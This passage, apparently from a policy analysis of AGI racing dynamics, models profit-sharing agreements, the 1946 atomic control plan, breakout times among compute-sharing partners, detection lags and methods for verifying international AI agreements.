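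The first factor is the size of the prize, which grows with the firm's own technology at rate β. The fraction is the firm's share, and γ measures how strongly that share depends on being ahead. If γ is 0, each firm gets half of its prize whatever the two firms do.

When the firms are level, the profits of one that advances alone grow at rate β + γ/2. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises at rate κ, so at technology level t it is 0.2e^(κt). Setting growth equal to the hazard gives the upper bound:

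(1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2) / 0.2).

With β = 0.3 and κ = 0.4, this is ln(4)/0.4 = 3.47 when γ is 1, and ln(1.5)/0.4 = 1.01 when γ is 0. For the lower bound, the growth rate is β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1), because the rival is still at the start. The table also gives the chance of a disaster before development stops, calculated by adding up the hazard up to that point.

| γ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Chance of disaster before both firms stop |
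|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.53 | 45% to 58% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 44% to 78% |

Equal shares therefore cut the chance of disaster at least in half compared with γ = 1, and the reduction may be much larger. In an equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this example, where one designated firm is the first to choose when to stop, both firms continue to the upper bound unless γ exceeds about 1.8.

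Equal shares remove the reward for being ahead, but the firms still don't stop at once, because each profits from improving its own technology. Raising the initial hazard from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the upper bound at γ = 1 from 3.47 to 1.73. Greater danger has no such effect in Tan's model, because a developer that waits there expects its rival to deploy, whereas a firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* can expect its rival to stop in response.

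### Windfall clauses and capped profits

A windfall clause is a promise to share any extraordinary profits from AGI, made before anyone knows who will earn them. Tan credits the idea to a 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues, and treats the clause as a treaty under which the leader pays the follower.

The leader's premium depends on who receives the money. In the example where V is 100, a leader that gives 40% of its gains to the follower has a premium of 6. If it gives the same amount to charities or countries outside the race, its premium is 38, because following is worth no more than before. A clause meant to benefit humanity may be fairer, but it does less to slow a race unless much of the money reaches the rivals or people they care about.

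Two equally matched developers lose nothing on average by agreeing before the race to split the prize equally, because half the prize is worth as much as an even chance of winning all of it. They gain if the agreement makes the race safer. Once one of them has won, it no longer has these reasons to share, and it will do so only if it bound itself in advance or still needs the other's cooperation.

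OpenAI used to limit what its investors could earn. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that the company promised Microsoft a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its initial $1 billion investment. Investors who provided $6.6 billion in late 2024 required that their money become debt unless OpenAI restructured without such caps. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with two state attorneys general to become a more traditional company, with its nonprofit foundation owning about a quarter of the stock.

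OpenAI's cap on investor returns never gave rivals a share, so it could weaken the motive to race only by making victory less profitable for investors. The company's experience suggests that a developer competing for capital will struggle to limit its gains alone. A clause that bound every developer would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others in raising capital.

A windfall clause also has to keep paying after AGI arrives, because that is when the follower needs its share most. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft have moved closer to this design. According to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the commentator's newsletter TechTrenches, the payments would once have ended when OpenAI reached AGI, but since April 2026 they run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress.

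### Joining the leader

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged that if a safer project came close to AGI, it would stop competing and offer that project its work rather than money. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. The charter doesn't specify what OpenAI would receive in return, but it states that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI. A developer that held this view would gain nothing extra from beating a project it trusted. OpenAI's investors would still gain more if OpenAI won, unless the agreement gave them a share of the gains.

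The pledge would be hard to carry out even with good intentions. OpenAI would have to judge a rival's progress, much of which the rival would keep secret. Two projects might also meet the condition at the same time, and the charter doesn't specify which should then assist the other.

OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the pledge, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026. But Euronews (2026) reports that the company's new principles, published that April, don't mention stepping aside. OpenAI's *Our principles* describes the company as "a much larger force in the world" than a few years ago and reserves the right to change its principles openly. Its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, supports a market where many companies succeed under common safety standards, but doesn't offer to merge with or assist a leader. So rivals would be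 unwise to rely on the pledge.

In a multinational project, no rival would win separately. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed. One is the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Under this plan, the main AI companies would merge or work through one international consortium, which would supply its models to the participating nations.

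Members of a joint project would receive the technology itself, so no winner would have to hand over its winnings afterward. Access to a model is also easier to share than profit, because two countries can use copies of the same model to develop medicines or run public services without leaving less for each other. If each obtained 80% of the value it would have had alone, both would be better off than with half, and neither would gain by developing the technology first. Merging the teams would also reduce the number of competitors. But the country hosting the hardware might be able to cut off the others' access.

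### Objections to sharing

Rivals may fail to agree on the shares. Suppose V is 100 and D is 50, and a common pace raises the chance of safety from 0.8 to 0.95. If we ignore sunk costs and give the frontrunner a 70% chance of winning an open race, the race is worth 46 to the frontrunner and 14 to the laggard. Both do better under an agreement that gives the frontrunner between about 51% and 83% of the gains. Even an unequal split removes the leader's premium if each developer's share is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on who finishes first.

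Optimism can still prevent a deal. If each developer believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each demands at least 51% of the gains, and no division satisfies both. Trusted tests of each side's capabilities could correct their estimates, but Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that if the talks failed, the rivals might race harder after learning how close they were.

A guaranteed share also encourages free riding. If the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's contest pool their profits and divide them equally, a firm that advances alone from an equal start keeps only half the benefit. Its profits then grow at 0.15, below the initial hazard of 0.2, so neither firm would advance alone, although both would gain by advancing together to 1.01. This loss of effort may be welcome because it slows a dangerous race. Free riding is more harmful if partners neglect safety work or break the agreed pace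 while still collecting their shares.

One answer is to make the share depend on keeping the agreement, so that a defector gives up its claim on the others' success. Kapelko's matchmaker similarly excludes companies that deal directly to avoid its fee. If each company gains 10 from a deal, pays 2 as its half of the fee and makes one deal per round, avoiding the fee saves it 2 once but loses it 8 in every later round. The threat of exclusion therefore deters any company that values a payoff in the next round at more than 0.2 times the same payoff now. It fails if the two companies can keep dealing with each other directly.

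Competition law is a more immediate obstacle for companies. They already face a lawsuit over their public statements about slowing down, which Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. An agreement to divide profits would be easier to attack than those statements, because it removes the reward for beating a competitor, which competition law exists to protect. Yildirim (2026) adds in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the companies' concern about antitrust law has led many people to suspect ulterior motives.

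Current proposals for an exemption wouldn't cover profit-sharing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a Senate proposal that would let companies exchange information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. OpenAI's policy chief said the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, but those talks concern safety, not dividing profits. A government could avoid the problem by taxing very large AI profits and distributing the revenue itself, since the companies would then need no agreement with each other. If the tax applied only above a high threshold, companies would still compete for ordinary customers. The tax would do little to change a foreign rival's incentives unless that rival's government received part of the money.

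Sharing through a single project also concentrates power. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that in September 2026 Altman warned against letting any one laboratory or country accumulate outsized power. A multinational project would be one laboratory, even if it had many owners. Rivals who share only income can keep separate laboratories, but each then keeps what it needs to race. A single project should also be compared with the likely end of an open race. Altman described to employees another endgame, which he called terrible, in which a single company uses self-improving AI to shut out every competitor. A project in which several governments hold a veto is less dangerous than that outcome, though more dangerous than several developers who all show restraint.

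Gains that consist of being stronger than a rival are the hardest to share. Suppose that of the 100 the leader would win, 60 is income it can divide and 40 is the value of military dominance. With s at 0.8 and I at 10, splitting the income equally still leaves a premium of 22. To remove that premium, the leader would have to give the follower about 73% of the income, and its dominance would make it hard for anyone to enforce the transfer.

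States that mainly want security have a better option, which is to control the most advanced system jointly so that neither can use it without the other's consent. Two states can both be secure if neither dominates, so the 40 drops out of the calculation and an equal split is enough. Joint control doesn't help with a state that wants dominance for its own sake, because giving a rival an equal say takes away part of what that state wants.

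## Spreading development across several sites and countries

Spreading development across several sites and countries could avoid the risk that the host of a joint project might seize it. It could also avoid the weakness of sharing only income, which leaves rivals with everything they need to race. If partners advance together and each holds only part of what the project requires, a defector has no head start and cannot take the whole project. A group of American consultants worked out this idea for atomic energy in 1946.

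### The atomic plan of 1946

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries and companies would keep the safer work, such as research with small reactors.

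The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could enforce a ban on atomic weapons while countries ran dangerous plants of their own. If the Authority alone were allowed to mine uranium or separate its isotopes, any country that did either would be breaking the rules, and nobody would have to prove its intent. They also thought a secret programme large enough to matter would be too big to hide.

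The Authority's plants were a weak point, since each would stand on some country's territory and no international guard could hold it against the host's army. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". A country that seized the plants on its soil would gain little over others with similar plants on theirs. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. The seizure would clearly warn the other countries, which could spend that year preparing. Spreading the plants would therefore make countries less tempted to seize them and less afraid that others would.

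The length of the warning depended on how much usable material a country would find in the plants it seized. The consultants wanted to keep stockpiles small and to make the material unusable for bombs ("denature" it). Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that denaturing was not technically possible, though people then believed it was. The warning might therefore have been shorter than the expected year.

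### Why the plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but gave it a smaller role and left mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to punish violators swiftly, possibly with an atomic attack. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would reveal nothing comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe compare this to a hidden American veto, because the United States could have collected the information and then abandoned the plan.

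The Soviet counterproposal reversed the risk. It would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months, forcing the United States to give up its bombs first. Neither side accepted the other's proposed order. In December 1946, ten members voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved international control. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic power and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a grave threat.

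Nobody built the distributed plants, so the failure is weak evidence of whether they would have deterred a seizure. It is better evidence of how hard it is to reach a balance when one side starts far ahead. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassures readers that a breakdown during the transition would leave the United States in a favourable position, because some of the plants would still be on its soil. This gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse, since until the last stages it would have risked cooperating with a rival that could still defect from a position of strength.

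### Breakout time with four equal partners

Breakout time is how long a defector needs to turn what it holds into a lead the others cannot undo. In the atomic plan, it was roughly the year a defector would need to make bombs after seizing a site. In AI development, it depends largely on how much computing power the defector controls and how soon the others respond.

Suppose four partners share their results and each holds a quarter of the computing power. At full speed they could together do 100 units of development a month, but they have agreed to do only 20. Progress is proportional to computing power, and a lead of 120 units is decisive. One partner then breaks the agreement and uses all its computing power for development.

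The defector does 25 units a month, only 5 more than the agreed pace. Even if the others never respond, it needs two years to build a decisive lead. If they respond after three months, it is 15 units ahead by then. Together, the other three can do 75 units a month, so they erase the lead in about nine days.

If all the computing power were at one central site, the host could seize all of it. The other participants would have none left to respond with, and the host would have a decisive lead in just over a month. The table compares these cases with less equal divisions.

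| Defector's share of computing power | Breakout time if nobody responds | Lead after three months | Monthly change in the lead once the others race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 months | 15 | Falls by 50 |
| 50% | 4 months | 90 | No change |
| 75% | 2.2 months | 165 | Grows by 50 |
| 100% (host of a central site) | 1.2 months | 300 | Grows by 100 |

A partner with half the computing power is a borderline case. If the others respond within four months, they can stop it from gaining a decisive lead, but they can't catch up with it.

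The result for equal partners also assumes that the other three pool their efforts. If they distrust one another and race separately, each does 25 units a month, the same as the defector, so the defector keeps its 15-unit lead. An agreement between four partners should therefore include a plan for any three of them to continue together.

A slower common pace makes defection easier, because it leaves a defector more computing power to switch to development. If the four partners do only 5 units a month, a defector gains 20 units a month on them and its breakout time falls from 24 months to 6. If they do 40, a lone defector falls behind even if they don't respond. Agreements that slow development sharply may therefore need faster detection and response than mild ones.

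Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that three racing laboratories would pass through AI takeoff in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much they devote to research. These figures come from an illustrative calibration, but the difference suggests how much speed a defector might recover by ignoring such a rule.

More computing power may also bring diminishing returns. If doubling it makes development only about 1.4 times as fast, the three remaining partners work 1.7 times as fast as the defector instead of three times as fast. They still catch up, but it takes longer.

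Adding partners makes each partner's share smaller. With ten equal partners and a pace of 20 units a month, a lone defector can do only 10, so three would have to defect together to exceed the pace. But there are also more partners to watch and more possible combinations of defectors.

### What gives a defector more than its share

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If this figure is a fair guide to computing power, an agreement that left the hardware in place could deter every country from defecting except the United States, which would be in the third row of the table. The Carnegie Endowment considers the American lead fragile because power grids, permits and political opposition limit new construction.

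A few companies own most AI computing capacity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that rising costs exclude almost every developer except Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, the AI companies that rely on their computing power, and the Chinese equivalents. Most countries would therefore need new data centres before they could be equal partners, and governments could pool money to build them.

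Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a tentative plan that accepts an unequal division of the project among nine founding countries. The United States would host half of the data centres and hold 52% of the votes, although major decisions would need wider support. To guard against the United States seizing the project, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

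Such a switch would remove the hardware from the defector's payoff, but only if it still worked after the host had taken control of the building. A host might disconnect a switch that depends on a signal from abroad. Chips that stop unless foreign partners keep renewing their permission would be harder to use after a seizure, but they would also let each partner halt the project in an ordinary dispute.

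#### Copied models and private knowledge

A developer can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and leave the original in place, whereas a host that seizes a reactor deprives others of it. Partners may get no warning of the copying. Copying spares a defector the delay of training a model from scratch, but it doesn't put the defector ahead of partners who hold the same model.

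Forethought suggests encrypting the weights, if this is technically feasible, and dividing them among the founding countries. Two-thirds of these countries would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model, so with nine founders the United States would need five others. But a project must decrypt a model to use it, unless special hardware can run it and keep it hidden. Someone could copy the model at any site where it runs. Forethought also acknowledges that involving more countries could make information security harder.

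A more efficient algorithm can make up for a defector's limited share of computing power. In the example with equal partners, a defector that secretly finds a method more than three times as efficient as the shared one can outpace the other three together. A rule requiring partners to share new methods promptly would reduce this danger, but a partner planning to defect has the strongest reason to break it.

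#### AI that speeds up its own development

A small lead matters more once AI systems do much of the research. Suppose four projects have equal computing power, and the percentage growth in each project's capability is proportional to its computing power multiplied by its current capability. If one project defects and the other three work together, the defector pulls away once it is more than three times as capable as they are. If the three work separately, any lead the defector has keeps growing.

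Response time therefore matters more here than in the earlier example, where the three could always catch up eventually. Here the three have to respond before the defector's advantage in capability outweighs their own advantage in hardware.

#### Training across distant sites

The other partners' three-quarters may also be less useful than it appears if their data centres can't work together. Chips that train one model must exchange results often, and connections between countries are slower than connections inside a building. Engineers can make the exchanges less frequent, but this usually makes training less efficient. If the largest models lose a lot of efficiency this way, three separate quarters may be little better than one large site when the partners need to train a new model quickly.

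Other parts of development are easier to divide. Separate experiments need little communication with each other, and so do copies of a finished model working on different research problems. As AI systems do more of the research, the distance between sites may matter less to the partners' response. The same techniques for dividing work would also help a defector combine many small data centres into one large project.

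### Sharing technology also creates rivals

Equal partners need similar technology as well as similar hardware, and sharing technology changes who is tempted to defect. The leader has less to gain by breaking away because it no longer starts ahead, while a laggard has more to gain because it can now compete for first place. But the laggard may also become more willing to cooperate, since it has less reason to fear domination by the leader.

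In 1946, Barnard and his fellow consultants faced the same problem with atomic secrets. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first negotiations might save as much as a year for a rival that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb. The consultants accepted some disclosure because other countries could not judge the plan without it. They wanted to release the rest in stages, with information on how to build the bomb coming last.

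Sharing information about the bomb risked helping the Soviet Union build one. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin had decided to copy the American process and that, in early 1946, even a translation of the published American account of the bomb project helped Soviet scientists. But the United States withheld information and still lost its monopoly when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

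Rivals may hesitate to share even safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists several reasons, including that sharing might make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival more than the other, or expose secrets about military technology and critical infrastructure. Partners could reduce these risks by sharing methods for testing a model but not for building it, though this would do less to equalize their capabilities.

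Sharing can make the outcome worse if the agreement later breaks down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes only a fraction Δ/e of the possible precautions, where Δ is its lead and e is the hostility between the teams. If the leader is 0.4 ahead of a fully hostile rival (e = 1), the risk of disaster is 60%. If sharing reduces the lead to 0.1, the risk rises to 90%.

Suppose the agreement prevents disaster while it lasts but has a 50% chance of breaking down. Without sharing, the total risk of disaster is 30%. Sharing lowers that risk only if it cuts the chance of breakdown to below 33%. If the leader started only 0.2 ahead, a cut to below 44% is enough. Sharing therefore adds less risk when the partners are already close.

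In this calculation, the breakdown is a return to a race between separate rivals. If only one partner leaves and the rest continue as a single project with most of the computing power, they may stay ahead without skimping as much on safety. Sharing is safer in that case, especially if the defector has the technology but too little hardware to exploit it. Sharing is most dangerous when each partner could build the next system alone and one departure would end the whole agreement.

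Gan identifies another drawback of increasing the number of capable developers. Each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the model, each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, provided that their number doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given level of research. Helping a lagging laboratory reach the frontier as an independent competitor could therefore speed up the others, but bringing it into a joint project would not necessarily do so.

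Spreading the hardware also does not remove the desire to win. In Gan's model, racing is riskier than following a common rule because laboratories compete for commercial leadership and do not account for the danger they impose on others. When racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the competition first eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk. When the chance is 25%, it eliminates 69%. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, the competition accounts for 65% and 44% of the difference, respectively. Balancing hardware among the partners may therefore work better if they also divide the profits.

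The leader still has to agree to give up its lead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommended scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. An agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. As in the dispute over the Baruch Plan, the leader may be unwilling to create a balance that would make defection less profitable.

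### When the losers can no longer retaliate

The threat to race after a defection works only if the others can still harm the defector by racing. A defector with a decisive lead keeps its gains whatever the others do.

Consider again the grim trigger with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. Ordinarily, a developer keeps cooperating if its weight on the future, δ, is at least 1/2. Now suppose that defection has a probability q of producing a decisive lead, after which the winner receives 5 in every later round. Otherwise the others retaliate and the defector receives 1 in every later round. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection only when

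δ ≥ 1 / (2(1 − q)).

If defecting has a 25% chance of bringing permanent dominance, the weight a developer must give the next round's payoff, relative to the current one, for cooperation to hold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. At a 40% chance, it rises to 0.83. Once the chance reaches 50%, no developer that discounts the future at all will cooperate. Patience stops helping because a patient developer gives more weight to future punishment but also to permanent dominance. If dominance is worth 10 per round instead of 5, cooperation becomes impossible when the chance is only about 22%.

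Distributed development can restore the threat by lowering q. In the example with four equal partners, a lone defector has almost no chance of a decisive lead if the others respond promptly and jointly, while the host of a central site could be nearly certain of one. The same partners, with the same patience, might therefore cooperate when development is distributed but not when it is centralized.

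Members could retaliate against a defector without racing it. Forethought's proposal would include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founding members because they are essential to making advanced chips, and these countries could refuse to supply a defector. This would probably do little to a data centre that was already running, but it could stop the defector from expanding or replacing its hardware. The threat is therefore stronger against a race that lasts years than against one that a defector could win in months.

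A country that fell behind in atomic weapons could still recover. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed four years later and was only three years behind with the hydrogen bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack. A country that reaches that point is therefore reasonably secure, even if its rival has more weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI.

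The atomic case also shows that a leader may badly misjudge its lead. Two senior American science officials warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years, but many policymakers expected to keep the monopoly for much longer. A government that overestimates its lead will also overestimate q, and may defect even though its partners could still respond.

Leads in AI currently appear to be much shorter, if the Mint article on data centres is right that Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. But comparisons of released models can leave out what companies have developed internally, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a defector's lead grows the longer its systems stay hidden.

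A lead of a few months is unlikely to be decisive at the current rate of progress. But if AI systems sped up their own development fivefold, a three-month lead would equal fifteen months of progress at today's rate.

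## Detecting a defection before it yields a lead

A defector can extend its lead only until the others notice and respond. In the pacing model, firms see each other's progress immediately, so the threat of a race deters both from defecting. But AI companies keep new models internal before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far they have advanced.

Fudenberg and Koh add this gap to their model. Each new model stays inside the company for a fixed detection lag, L. Until its release, it earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. Suppose that both firms have been pacing at the speed of safety progress, g, and one secretly switches to full speed. It gains 1 − g on its rival in each unit of time, so when the rival sees the first of the faster models, the defector is ahead by

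L(1 − g).

The rival then races too, but neither firm can exceed full speed, so the defector keeps this lead for good.

With a constant hazard, the formula for the value of defecting simplifies to

T − (T − P)e^(−L/T),

where T is the value of racing alone and P is the value of racing together. With no lag, the defector gets only P. As the lag grows, its payoff rises towards T.

In the running example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9), defecting is worth

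0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L),

while pacing is worth 0.400. The two are equal when L is about 0.61. At that point the defector's lead is about 0.30, which makes its profits 36% higher than they would be in a level race and its rival's 46% lower. If the lag is any longer, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.

This critical lag, L*, depends heavily on the danger:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Defector's lead at detection |
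|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | Any lag | No limit |

At a hazard of 1 or more, defecting doesn't benefit a firm even if its rival never finds out, and below 0.5 the firms prefer to race anyway. Between these cutoffs, firms that consider AI less dangerous need faster detection to deter defection. Slower safety progress also requires faster detection. If g falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at a hazard of 0.9, the critical lag falls from 0.61 to 0.25.

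The model's unit of time has no fixed length. If it is a year, the critical lag is about seven months, but the other values then imply that a year of racing has a 59% chance of disaster and that firms value a profit next year at only 5% of the same profit today. If the unit is ten years, the critical lag is about six years, the hazard from racing is 9% a year, and the discount rate is 30% a year. Neither set of figures is an estimate for AI. Whatever the unit, a race that lasts as long as the critical lag has a 42% chance of disaster.

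The game-theoretic model is probably too optimistic because it assumes that hidden AI models earn nothing. If a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, it will gain more than L(1 − g) before anyone notices.

### How likely detection must be

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks the same question about a pause between two states, one six months behind the other. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so a follower that secretly keeps developing while the leader pauses needs 12 months to draw level. The leader has to detect the breach and restart its programme within that time.

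The time available to detect cheating shrinks during the pause because both states keep adding computing power. A follower that starts cheating after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter a breach. In Gan's example, the payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. If the leader has a probability x of detecting the breach in time, the follower expects

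3.2(1 − x) + 1.0x

from cheating. This is no more than the 2.5 it gets from complying when x is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The general expression is (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction that set the required weight on the future under the grim trigger.

To have a 32% chance of detecting a breach within 12 months, inspectors must be able to find one in 31 months on average. If they have only 5.7 months, that average must fall to 15 months to keep the same chance. Faster detection costs more, and each state will pay no more than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's assumed costs, the states can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both states also commit to the same verified safety research, the limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's plan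 includes a five-year pause.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a state that calculates as the model assumes, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to find a breach within about five months on average. At Gan's prices, inspections that fast would cost each state more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

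These figures are illustrative and based on the assumption that being overtaken is a decisive loss. In Gan's own calibration, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after resuming development. The time limit therefore matters only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead.

### When news of restraint travels slowly

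A detection lag can hide restraint as well as defection. *Racing to Ruin* includes a version in which a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, it keeps advancing, which takes profits from the firm that stopped and exposes both to disaster.

The paper's example has α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1 while either firm is still advancing. In units of current profit, each firm's payoff is 10 if both stop immediately and 1.18 if both race forever. The table gives the payoff to a firm that stops first, when its rival will stop on hearing the news, and to a firm that keeps racing until it hears that its rival has already stopped.

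| Average delay | Stopping first | Stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |
| 0.01 | 9.88 | 9.95 |

If the average delay is longer than 15 units, a firm does worse by stopping first than by racing until disaster strikes, so racing is an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which the firms stop together because each expects the other to.

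The longest tolerable average delay is 15 units, even though a disaster arrives after 1 unit on average. At that delay, the news arrives before a disaster only about 6% of the time. Stopping is still worth the risk because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. Firms that care less about the future need faster news. If the discount rate is 1 instead of 0.1, the limit falls to 1.5 units.

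When news travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, provided neither suspects that the other might never be willing to stop. But each would rather stop second, because it can keep advancing until it hears that its rival has stopped. Faster news shrinks the advantage of stopping second, from 2.2 at an average delay of 1 to 0.07 at a delay of 0.01, while every moment that neither stops still lowers both firms' payoffs. As the delay approaches zero, so does the expected distance they advance beyond the point where fully informed firms would have stopped.

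Monitoring must detect defections and also give a developer that slows down a quick and convincing way to prove it. Otherwise, its rivals can't respond by slowing down too.

### Knowing capabilities and seeing actions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams usually take greater risks when they know one another's capabilities, which seems to contradict these results. But those teams choose only once, whereas the firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models can see and respond to each other's actions.

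In practice, the same inspection may reveal both capabilities and actions. Suppose that an agreement prevents disaster while it lasts, and that two fully hostile teams race if it breaks down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with µ = 1, the risk of disaster in that race is 0.50 if the teams know nothing about capabilities and 0.67 if they know everything about them. Monitoring that reveals capabilities therefore lowers the total risk only if it cuts the chance of a breakdown by more than a quarter, for example from 40% to below 30%.

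Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting only whether each side kept to the limit, without revealing how capable its models are. This would also protect commercial and military secrets. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten security. Gan's monitoring costs leave out this danger, so they may be too low.

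### What monitors can find, and how fast

To verify an AI agreement, monitors would need to check how developers use the computing power they declare and whether anyone is secretly using more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six ways to do this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main gap |
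|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What the chips have been running | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Work that differs from what the developer declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing power that the declared work doesn't account for | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
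| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of breach | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Any kind of breach | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | Other countries may be unable to confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that together they would be harder to defeat. States could start using the last three with little preparation. The others, which rely on hardware, are more precise, but a determined state could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

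#### Data centres that monitors know about

Monitoring power use may give the quickest warning at a known site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether five-minute stretches of power readings reveal AI training even when the operator tries to conceal it. Most ways of concealing it fail, and those that make detection harder also slow the training or make it less efficient. The detector flags only a small share of the five-minute stretches from the best-hidden runs, but that share is still several times the 1% false-alarm rate.

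This difference adds up, because a day contains 288 such stretches. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a site with no hidden run would set off the alarm about three times a day. A hidden run that set it off in 4% of stretches would do so about twelve times a day, so monitors might have good grounds for suspicion within days. This calculation treats each stretch as independent, which may make detection look faster than it would be.

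Power readings are more useful for enforcing a ban on large training runs than for enforcing a common pace of development. They can show that a site is training a model, but under a common pace every partner may train models, so monitors need to know how fast those models are improving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes such a ban and would require continuous on-site checks of how declared sites use their chips, including their power, heat and network traffic. The draft notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

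#### Chips and sites that nobody declared

Sensors at declared sites can't detect a secret one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. Monitors could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. According to the paper, a site with the power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would be difficult to hide, but it might be possible.

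A million chips would be about 5% of the total. If they were as powerful as the average chip and all worked on one project, they could do 5 units of development a month in the earlier example, where all the partners together could do 100. That is too slow to overtake partners who keep to a common pace of 20. Missing chips are more dangerous under a stricter agreement, because if everyone else had paused, the secret project would build a decisive lead of 120 units in two years.

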